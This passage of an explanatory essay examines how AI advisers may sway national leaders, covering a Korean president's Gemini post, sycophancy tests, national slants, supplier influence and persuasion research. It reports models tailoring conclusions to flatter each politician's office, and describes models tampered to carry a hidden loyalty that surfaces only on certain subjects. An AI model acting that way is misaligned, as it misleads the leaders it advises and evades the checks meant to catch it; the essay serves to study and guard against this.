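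Some of that change was reasonable, because a president's own criminal case is relevant to whether he should meet investigators every week. A good human adviser would have considered it too. The final answer shows that Gemini did not agree with everything.

Lee's office replied that he had used AI only to look up the law. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee "was not asking AI about how to govern". According to SBS's *청와대 "이 대통령, AI 팩트 찾는 도구로 쓴 것…국정 운영 주장 왜곡"*, Sung pointed out that Lee had taken the same position at a televised Cabinet meeting on 13 October. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show how basic his critics' mistake was, not because he did not know the answer.

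The 13 October statement is good evidence that Gemini did not cause the decision. The office's account of the post is less helpful to Lee. An official told reporters that the post was not a word-for-word copy of Gemini's answer and that "unconstitutional" was Lee's own view, but readers who saw the heading "I asked Gemini" could not have known which sentences were the president's.

The two sides' Gemini answers do not really contradict each other, because Lee's post dealt with the law and Na's answer with the appearance of independence. Seoul Shinmun's *"중수청도 지휘받는 청장"… 李, 국무회의 배제론 일축* (2026) quotes Han Sang-hie, an emeritus law professor at Konkuk University, as saying that the president could legally invite the agency chiefs but that by custom it was far from desirable. A good adviser would have told Lee about both the law and the appearance of independence, but his post mentioned only the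 law. Without his prompt, nobody can tell whether Gemini left out the second point, Lee's question excluded it, or he cut it from the answer.

Choi Eun-seok, a People Power Party spokesman, suggested another cause. He said chatbots can adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so Lee's Gemini might have become a "treacherous courtier" that repeated the president's own logic. There is no evidence that this happened. Lee's opponents also got answers they liked, so the wording of each question may alone explain the difference.

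The argument did not change the policy. *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kim Ji-yong attended another Cabinet meeting on 27 October. But Lee's openness let his opponents challenge the answer within hours. President Donald Trump has been more guarded. When asked how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

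### When the prompt names a politician

AlgorithmWatch's tests provide pairs of prompts that anyone can compare, which the Korean dispute lacked. In the case described earlier, a model's assessment of the evidence favoured strong AI regulation in its reply to a Social Democrat's office and caution in its reply to a Christian Democrat's.

AlgorithmWatch ran many such variations automatically, changing the minister's name, the source of an argument or the phrasing. Language models assessed the answers, and people checked some of them. Both politicians' emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, but this did not prevent the reversal. This is less encouraging than the result in *FIGS*, where an instruction to be accurate removed most of the sycophancy.

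The prompt may have made the reversal more likely, because it told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which could reasonably mean supporting each office's case. But an official preparing a brief might well write something similar, and the model presented its conclusion as an assessment of the evidence. In some other tests, the model pointed out that the user wanted support for a particular view.

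As in the nuclear power test, a model discounted an argument that did not fit its source. It rated a case for spending restraint as less credible because the argument came from the Social Democrats, who usually favour public investment. An AI adviser that did this could cause a leader to miss a change in a party's or ministry's position.

An official who checks such a brief for false statements may find none, because the slant lies in which true considerations the model stresses and how strongly. AlgorithmWatch therefore supports advising officials to try several prompts for the same question.

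### What models learn about countries

Hiding the user's identity does not remove a slant that comes from training data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested several models for this kind of slant in foreign policy advice. It used 400 scenarios written by international relations scholars and collected more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. The scenarios covered alliances, crises between great powers, and cooperation on problems such as migration.

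CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some widely used models favored escalation much more than others. A government that switches suppliers could therefore get a more hawkish adviser without intending to.

All the models were also more likely to recommend escalation in a crisis to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. But they strongly preferred cooperation in general, particularly for the United States and Britain. The training data may explain this combination, since a great deal of writing in English describes Washington and London both using force and building alliances. CSIS also attributes the country differences to the training data.

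Such a difference can be reasonable. The United States has larger forces and more allies than most countries, so a threat that works for Washington might fail for another government. We can't call the difference a bias without knowing how much of it those facts justify, and we can't learn that by counting answers on a benchmark. The models tested are also old by now, since CSIS published the results in 2025.

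Human advisers have national assumptions too. An American official has usually studied at American universities and read American accounts of past crises, and may overlook how Chinese leaders will see a move. The model's assumptions are easier to expose because a tester can change the countries' names and keep everything else the same, but has no way to learn how an American diplomat would have answered if he had grown up in China.

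CSIS recommends further training to fit models to each agency's strategic needs. That could remove an unwanted slant, but someone has to decide how readily the adviser should recommend force, which gives considerable influence to whoever directs the training.

### Who builds the adviser

The organisation that builds an AI adviser can affect its advice without speaking to the leader. It chooses the examples used in training, writes the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, and decides which sources the system can search. If a foreign ministry builds the system on its own cables, ambassadors' reports will be easy to find and the defence ministry's objections may be missing. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, the CIA was both the plan's main advocate and the main source of information about it. A single agency that controlled the leader's AI could gain a similar advantage on every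 subject.

A private supplier has its own interests, which may include government contracts, lighter regulation or the owner's political causes. The American government's experience with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why officials worry about the choice of supplier. Grok is also relevant to presidential advice because Trump has reportedly asked it questions.

The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, found Grok too easily influenced by biased data or outside meddling. In a 2024 review, the National Security Agency judged Grok a bigger security risk than Anthropic's Claude. A warning from the purchasing agency's head, Ed Forst, reached the White House, and Trump's chief of staff,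 Susie Wiles, called a senior xAI executive. Agencies reportedly used Grok less afterwards, except to play the enemy in wargames.

These reviews do not show that Musk or xAI slanted any advice to the government, and the account is second-hand, from a magazine openly hostile to Musk. Officials reportedly worried most that outsiders could influence the system, which is more a security problem than an ownership one. The case is better evidence that governments can investigate a supplier and move their work elsewhere.

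A supplier can also use its influence openly. The same article describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and unmanned weapons. People will disagree about the refusal, but a company was limiting what a government could do with its system.

Human advisers also have interests of their own. A general has the army's interests to defend, and a businessman who advises a president may have contracts at stake. But a leader normally knows who employs the general and can discount what he says about the army's budget. A leader reading a brief may not know which company's model helped to write it. Several ministries may also use the same supplier, whereas their human staffs at least have different interests. A government can reduce both problems by naming the system on each brief and using more than one supplier.

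### Finding and correcting a slant

A small slant is much easier to find in a model than in a person, because a model can answer hundreds of test questions. Suppose testers write a set of cases in which a firm response and a conciliatory one are equally justified. An unbiased adviser would recommend each half the time, but the model recommends the firm response 55% of the time. The testers would need about 780 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this slant at the usual 5% significance level.

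Software can put 780 cases to a model in a day. An official who makes two comparable recommendations a week would need seven and a half years to produce as many, and circumstances would have changed by then. The hard part is writing balanced cases. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the politician, country or company they mention.

How hard the slant is to correct depends on its source. An aide can reduce sycophancy in a minute by instructing the system to put accuracy first. A national slant is harder to correct because people disagree about what the right advice is. If the slant comes from the supplier, the government may have to replace a system that its officials use every day. Replacing a biased official is quicker, but a successor from the same agency will probably have much the same interests.

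### Tampering and hidden loyalty

Ordinary tests work best when a slant appears regularly. A foreign intelligence service, an employee of the supplier or an official inside the government could tamper with a model so that it gives sound advice on nearly everything and favours a particular country, company or person only when certain subjects come up. A test with 780 cases will miss the slant if none of them touches those subjects.

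There is no publicly confirmed case of a leader's AI adviser having such a hidden loyalty, but cruder tampering has happened. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were out of place. They would have found it far harder to notice a change that made one option in a brief look slightly less risky.

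Human advisers can also have hidden loyalties. Günter Guillaume, a close aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, was an East German spy, and Brandt resigned after Guillaume's arrest in 1974. Counterintelligence officers had identified Guillaume partly from old radio messages in which East Berlin congratulated him on family events. A spy's past, family or communications with his employers can give him away, but a tampered model may have no communications to intercept.

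Investigators would instead have to find out who supplied the model's training data, who could edit its instructions, and what changed between versions. They can do this only if the supplier kept records and lets the government see them. The leader's staff can also put important questions to a second model from an unrelated supplier. If the two models disagree sharply on one subject but on little else, the staff have a reason to investigate, although the cause may be an innocent difference in training.

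## How can presentation sway a leader without a false statement?

The writer of a one-page brief has to leave out most of what the staff know and choose the order and wording of the rest. These choices can favour one policy even when every sentence is true. Human officials have long used them on purpose. An AI adviser also makes them whenever it summarises a file, often without being asked to take a side.

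### Two accurate briefs on one crisis

Suppose a neighbouring state has moved 20,000 troops to the border. The leader's staff know the following:

- The neighbour holds an exercise there every autumn. Last year 14,000 troops took part.
- It has built new fuel depots near the border, but nobody has seen the field hospitals it would need in a war.
- Analysts put the chance of an attack within a month at 30%.
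- The leader's country reinforced the border in three earlier standoffs. The neighbour withdrew the first two times, and the third time a clash killed eleven soldiers.
- In an attack, the whole border district would fall. Two extra brigades could hold half of it.

One adviser sends this brief:

> The neighbour has 20,000 troops on the border, 6,000 more than last autumn, and has built new fuel depots there. An attack within a month is a serious possibility. You could (1) reinforce the border with two brigades, (2) bomb the depots or (3) do nothing. The neighbour withdrew after two earlier reinforcements. If the neighbour attacks, the brigades would save half the border district. They will leave at 6 p.m. unless you object.

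Another adviser sends this one:

> The neighbour holds an exercise on the border every autumn, and nobody has seen the field hospitals it would need for a war. An attack within a month is unlikely. You could (1) telephone the neighbour's president, (2) wait for better satellite pictures or (3) reinforce the border with two brigades. The last time we reinforced, a clash killed eleven soldiers. In an attack, we would lose half the border district even with the brigades. The call will go ahead at 6 p.m. unless you object.

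Both briefs would pass a fact-check, but a leader who read only the first would probably send the brigades, while one who read only the second would probably make the call. AlgorithmWatch gives a peacetime example of an official asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. The chatbot could recommend charging drivers because that is efficient, or public transport because it serves all income levels. Both answers are defensible, but they rely on different meanings of "best".

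### Which options the leader sees

Reinforcing with two brigades looks moderate in the first brief, where the alternatives are bombing and doing nothing, but drastic in the second, where the alternatives are making a telephone call and waiting.

Psychologists have measured this effect in shoppers. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people choosing between a cheaper camera and a more expensive one split evenly. When the researchers added a third camera at almost twice the price of the second, 57% chose the second camera, now the middle option, and 22% chose the cheapest.

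Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that bureaucrats like to leave a president only one real option, which they put in the middle. His joking example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

The options that American officials drew up on Vietnam in November 1964 came close to this. A working group under William Bundy, a senior State Department official, set out three: carry on as before, bomb North Vietnam hard and fast until it gave in, or increase the pressure gradually while remaining open to talks. Withdrawal was not on the list. Bundy favoured the third option, the middle course. On 1 December President Lyndon Johnson approved a short first phase close to existing policy and agreed in principle to gradual bombing afterwards. The list may not have caused that decision, because several of his advisers already wanted gradual pressure, but it made the gradual course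 look like the sensible compromise.

An AI adviser could produce such a list by accident. If an official asks for three options, the model may well supply a mild one, a middle one and an extreme one, because a lot of policy writing presents options that way. The leader may then think the middle option is the reasonable one just because it falls between the other two.

### What comes first, and what happens if the leader does nothing

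The favoured option comes first in each brief, where a hurried reader is most likely to give it proper attention. Each brief's last sentence probably matters more, because it makes the favoured option the default, which will happen unless the leader steps in.

Political experience does not seem to protect people from being swayed by presentation. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

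An AI adviser can easily make one option the default if it drafts the order as well as the brief. If an aide asks it for "a summary and the paperwork for the recommended option", the leader will get one option that needs only a signature and several others that would need another hour's work.

### What the brief leaves out

The first brief doesn't mention the clash or the missing hospitals, and the second doesn't mention the depots or the two withdrawals. The second also omits the troop numbers, so the leader won't learn that this year's force is much larger than last year's.

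No brief can include everything, so an omission is not in itself a sign of slant. It matters if the missing fact could have changed the leader's choice. The colour of the neighbour's tents could not have changed it, but the deaths of the eleven soldiers could, because they are the best evidence in the file that reinforcement can go wrong.

### Saving half the district or losing half

"The brigades would save half the border district" and "we would lose half the border district even with the brigades" describe the same outcome, but people respond to them differently, including people whose job is to weigh such outcomes.

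In a classic 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of death at the time of the operation. Among doctors told how many patients lived, such as 90 out of 100 surviving surgery, 84% chose surgery. Among those given the same figures as numbers of deaths, 50% chose surgery.

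Sheffer and colleagues found that wording also strongly affected politicians' choices between safe and risky policies. Payne's border experiments showed that wording that emphasizes losses affects language models too, so an alarming phrase in an ambassador's cable could affect an AI adviser's advice to the leader.

### How sure the adviser sounds

If the estimated chance of an attack is 30%, one brief could describe an attack as "a serious possibility" and another as "unlikely", and neither description would be false.

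In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Giving a number removes that ambiguity but can leave unclear how much evidence supports the estimate. "30%" looks equally solid whether it comes from months of intelligence or from a model that had almost nothing to go on but was asked for a number. The leader needs to know how much evidence there is as well as the estimate.

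An adviser can also pile up facts that support one side. Each of these briefs gives only a few, but an AI could find twenty more for either side in seconds.

### A leader who knows the report is slanted

Learning an adviser's habits and allowing for them may not be enough to protect a leader from being swayed, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their mathematical example is about a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers can describe the border crisis.

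The leader will reinforce the border only if an attack seems at least 50% likely. This threshold makes sense if reinforcing needlessly is as bad as failing to reinforce before an attack. The leader initially puts the chance of an attack at 30%, and so won't reinforce without further information. The adviser wants reinforcement whether or not an attack is coming. It can't lie, but it can choose what to investigate.

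Suppose the adviser chooses to look for fuel depots, which always appear before an attack but also appear in 3/7 of cases when no attack is coming. The adviser truthfully reports whether they are there.

The neighbour would attack in 30 of 100 such crises, and the adviser would report depots in all 30. In the other 70, it would report depots 30 times and no depots 40 times. Half of its 60 reports of depots would precede an attack, so when the leader hears of depots, the chance of an attack is 50%, which is just enough to act on.

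| Information the leader gets | How often the leader reinforces | How often that is the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 70% |
| Report on depots | 60% | 70% |
| The whole truth | 30% | 100% |

The leader reinforces in 60% of crises despite knowing that only 30% of them involve an attack and knowing exactly how the adviser chose the test. The report also doesn't benefit the leader. In every 100 crises, the leader prepares for all 30 attacks instead of none, but also reinforces needlessly 30 times, and the leader considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad.

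The adviser can't push the figure above 60%. If depots appeared in more than 3/7 of the peaceful cases, a report of depots would leave the chance of an attack below 50%, and the leader would ignore it. In general, when the leader starts below the threshold,

highest share of crises in which the leader acts = starting probability ÷ threshold.

Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

A leader could defend against this by refusing to act on any probability below 80%. By the formula, the adviser could then get reinforcement at most 37.5% of the time, and only by finding a much more discriminating test. With that test, only 7.5 of every 100 crises would end in needless reinforcement, so the leader would be right 92.5% of the time. The rule is hard to keep, because a leader who regards the two mistakes as equally bad will want to act on a report that puts the chance of an attack at 60%. An adviser that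 expects the leader to give in has no reason to look for a better test.

### Where an AI adviser differs from the model

The calculation assumes that the adviser chooses the test in advance and reports the result whatever it is, which economists call commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) notes that the reasons for assuming commitment vary by case. American prosecutors, for example, must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and a school's grading policy can be public. A human adviser is usually under no such obligation and can quietly drop an unwelcome finding.

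Software comes closer to commitment in one respect, since the same version with the same instructions behaves much the same way from one crisis to the next. But someone can change either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a report that is sometimes honest and sometimes dictated by an interested party, when the reader can't tell which. A leader is in that position if the supplier or an official can secretly edit the AI's instructions.

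The assumption least likely to hold is that the leader knows how the adviser chose its evidence. Nobody gives a leader a list of the signs a language model tends to mention and how often each is a false alarm. If the leader wrongly believed that depots appeared only before attacks, a report of depots would seem conclusive. The adviser could then choose an even more common sign and get reinforcement more than 60% of the time, at least until the leader noticed how often no attack followed.

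In the model, the adviser and the leader also begin with the same 30% estimate, and the leader has no other source of information. Real advisers and leaders may disagree from the start, a case Alonso and Câmara analyse in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. The model's leader also calculates probabilities perfectly, which few people do.

The adviser in the theoretical model wants a particular decision. A language model might not want anything, and any slant in its advice may come from its training or its prompt. The theoretical model fits best when someone who wants a particular decision controls the AI. For example, a defence official could choose which indicators the AI reports, and so influence the leader while truthfully saying that its findings are accurate.

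### More facts persuade more

The best evidence on how AI persuades people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

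Opinions moved by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when they told it to focus on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically, were less effective than the plain instruction to persuade. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

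Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring for leaders, because much about their views and history is public. But Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, according to the overview in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The overview also reports that AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence in experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland.

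The extra claims were not always true. Fact-checking software rated 81% of claims as accurate across all conditions. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining their most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

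The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that a model could be about as persuasive using only true claims if it could find enough of them. Having every figure in a brief checked protects a minister against error, but the number of figures can still sway the minister.

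Conversations with a model were also more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A leader who questions a chatbot alone may therefore be easier to influence than one who reads a page staff prepared with the same system. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

### AI against expert persuaders

Those experiments did not compare AI with the skilled people it would compete with in a leader's office. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, got about eight hours of paid research time, and earned more for being more persuasive.

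The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at about the debaters' speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its factual claims from 37 per conversation to roughly 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from the number of claims it makes, but the comparison isn't perfect, because the limits also changed the speed and length of its replies.

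The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. One conversation probably has little effect on a leader's general outlook after a few months. But a leader deciding whether to send brigades at six o'clock makes that decision while the effect is close to full strength, and may not be able to reverse it later.

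Both studies measured what AI can do when told to persuade. Kristersson gives no such instruction when he asks for a second opinion. But a staff member who favours reinforcement could ask a model to "make the strongest case", and the leader would receive the result as a briefing.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested text that nobody had meant to be persuasive. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests over ethnic representation. Some participants read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely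 liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary account averaged 3.57, a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant, the effect doubled to 0.28. A conservative slant moved readers 0.13 standard deviations the other way, and most of that shift was among readers who were already conservative.

The result for the ordinary account is the most relevant to a leader, because it does not depend on anyone having an agenda. It is also the least robust, since the effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The study covered only two events and one model, and it measured opinions straight after reading. Karell called the effects "modest" in a release on AlphaGalileo, but said they could compound if someone often uses chatbots for facts. This would apply to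 a minister who reads AI summaries every day, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects build up.

A University of California San Diego study of shopping found a much larger effect. AI summaries of product reviews often made the tone more positive. According to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says this made customers "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 70 participants and involved no real purchases. Staff use AI most often for summarising, and a summary of ambassadors' cables could change their tone in the same way.

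Conversations with slanted models can affect political choices too. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were mayors and divide extra money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants could discuss the choice with a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly made liberal or conservative for some of them. Members of both parties moved their budgets towards the chatbot's slant, even when it conflicted with their own politics. People who said they knew more about AI moved less.

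A slanted model can also influence people while they write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards. This study is the closest test of how Karsten Wildberger works with Claude. He chooses his own subjects and can reject what he doesn't like, but the participants could also reject suggestions.

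In another experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy and saw a biased AI's answer each time. Their judgements became more biased as they worked with it. If advice works in the same way, switching off a biased adviser would not immediately undo its influence, because the leader would already have adopted some of its bias.

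### Would leaders be harder to persuade?

None of the AI experiments tested national leaders. Most participants were online volunteers who earned a few pounds or dollars, had no staff to consult and would not face the consequences of the decision.

Leaders usually know more about an issue than such volunteers, and knowledge seems to help a little. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. But no leader can be an expert on everything from pensions to missile defence, and leaders are most likely to consult an AI on the subjects they know least about.

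A leader with firm views should be harder to sway. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, if the leader and the adviser both began by thinking an attack only 10% likely, the adviser could persuade the leader to reinforce at most 20% of the time. Yet the British participants who started out opposed to a policy were not especially hard to convert. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. Many may have been only mildly opposed. A prime minister who has campaigned for a policy for twenty years has more reasons to stick with it, including avoiding the embarrassment of changing course in public.

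The strongest protection is probably a rival source. Suppose the leader in the depots example also has an ambassador who judges correctly whether an attack is coming 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the depots. If the adviser reports depots but the ambassador expects no attack, the chance of an attack drops from 50% to 20%, and the leader does not reinforce. The leader would then reinforce in 30% of crises instead of 60%, and would be right 88% of the time. An adviser that knew about the ambassador could choose a test better suited to its aim, but even with the best one, the leader would reinforce in only about 43% of crises. The ambassador would help much less if the embassy drafted its reports with the same AI.

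Experience is a less reliable defence. The doctors in McNeil's study made decisions about cancer for a living, and the politicians in Sheffer's made policy, but the way the researchers presented the options still changed what both groups chose. Leaders also have less time per decision than most experts, so they depend more on whoever writes the summary.

Trust could make the AI's influence either stronger or weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A chief of staff who has worked with a leader for fifteen years may be far more persuasive than a champion debater typing to a stranger, so the AI's lead over humans might disappear. But the leader also knows the chief of staff's leanings and can allow for them more easily than for a language model's.

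Even if leaders' opinions moved as far as the volunteers' did, many of their decisions would stay the same. Suppose a leader will send reinforcements if they put the chance of an attack at 50% or more, and an AI's account of the border crisis raises their estimate by ten percentage points. The decision changes only if the leader started between 40% and 50%. A leader who started at 15% would still do nothing, and one who started at 70% would have sent reinforcements anyway. Presentation therefore has the most influence on close decisions, when leaders are also most likely to ask for another opinion.

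## How much weight would leaders give to an AI adviser?

How far an AI adviser shifts a leader's opinion depends on how much the leader trusts its judgement over his or her own. Psychologists measure this as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

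Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 30%, hears an adviser say 70%, and settles on 50%. The leader has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the leader ignored the advice, and 1 means the leader adopted it outright. The weight falls below 0 when people move away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that this happens in perhaps less than 5% of cases.

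A high weight is good or bad depending on who is more accurate. If the leader and the adviser have no bias and make unrelated errors, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

leader's variance ÷ (leader's variance + adviser's variance).

If the leader and the adviser are both typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the right weight for the adviser's estimate is 0.5. If the adviser is typically wrong by 10, the right weight is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting that advice even though the evidence favours it. A leader who gave every AI system a weight of 0.6 would rely too much on poor systems and too little on excellent ones.

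### Typical weights for people and machines

People usually give other people's advice less weight than it deserves. An early review of the experiments put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later analysis that pooled many studies found an average of 0.39, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. In the pooled studies, participants gave a weight of about 0.48 to advisers the researchers presented as good and 0.32 to those presented as poor. When participants knew nothing about the adviser, they gave more weight to advice on uncertain matters (0.55), which make up most of a leader's questions, than to advice on questions with a definite answer (0.35).

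Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound too low. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers in the field to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

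In another experiment, 70 national security experts relied less on an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. A conference poster by Rebholz (2023) also reports that experts gave all advice less weight than laypeople did, and didn't distinguish between advice from algorithms and advice from people. Senior officials are probably more like these experts than like the volunteers who guessed weights from photographs.

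The preference for machines also looks weaker in a recent experiment with AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts and revised them after getting advice. On average, they gave nearly the same weight to a personal AI (0.41) as to a human expert (0.44). A second calculation, which counts large disagreements more heavily, gave 0.55 for each of these advisers and 0.65 for an "enterprise" AI, the kind an organisation supplies. The enterprise AI's lead could be chance, because the plausible range for the human expert alone ran from 0.37 to 0.71. When participants heard from both AI systems, they gave their own first judgement only about a third of the weight.

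People can also admire an adviser without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or got no advice. They rated the model as significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups' final donations did not differ. The persuasion experiments may therefore overstate how much an AI adviser would influence decisions, because researchers told the AI to change people's minds. A leader's praise for a chatbot is also poor evidence of the chatbot's influence on policy.

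### When people trust a machine too little or too much

Algorithm aversion is most common after a visible mistake. Logg and colleagues describe experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make an error became less likely to choose it, even when it was more accurate than they were. They forgave their own errors more easily than the algorithm's. An AI adviser that embarrassed a prime minister once could therefore lose its influence even if it were still better than the staff. People also tend to prefer human advice on matters of taste. When asked to imagine being patients, they followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's.

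Automation bias is more likely when a task is hard or time is short. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors from automation bias with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right, so they are likely to miss its rare mistakes.

Both tendencies can kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Two of the causes were faulty automated identification and a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

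### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on these tendencies in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden.

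After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. They randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. To test this, they combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%.

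The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are modest, and the figure for the top of the index rests on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias, since it was right to change whenever the advice corrected a mistake. People who did badly in practice provide better evidence. Among them, accuracy in using the algorithm's suggestions rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

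Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, while those who got all five right changed 18%. Telling participants that the source had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Participants changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the source was still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI.

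Many leaders have used a chatbot without learning how one works, which would put them near the middle of the index, where reliance was greatest. But leaders tend to be confident in their own judgement, which would reduce their reliance.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's suggestion against the picture.

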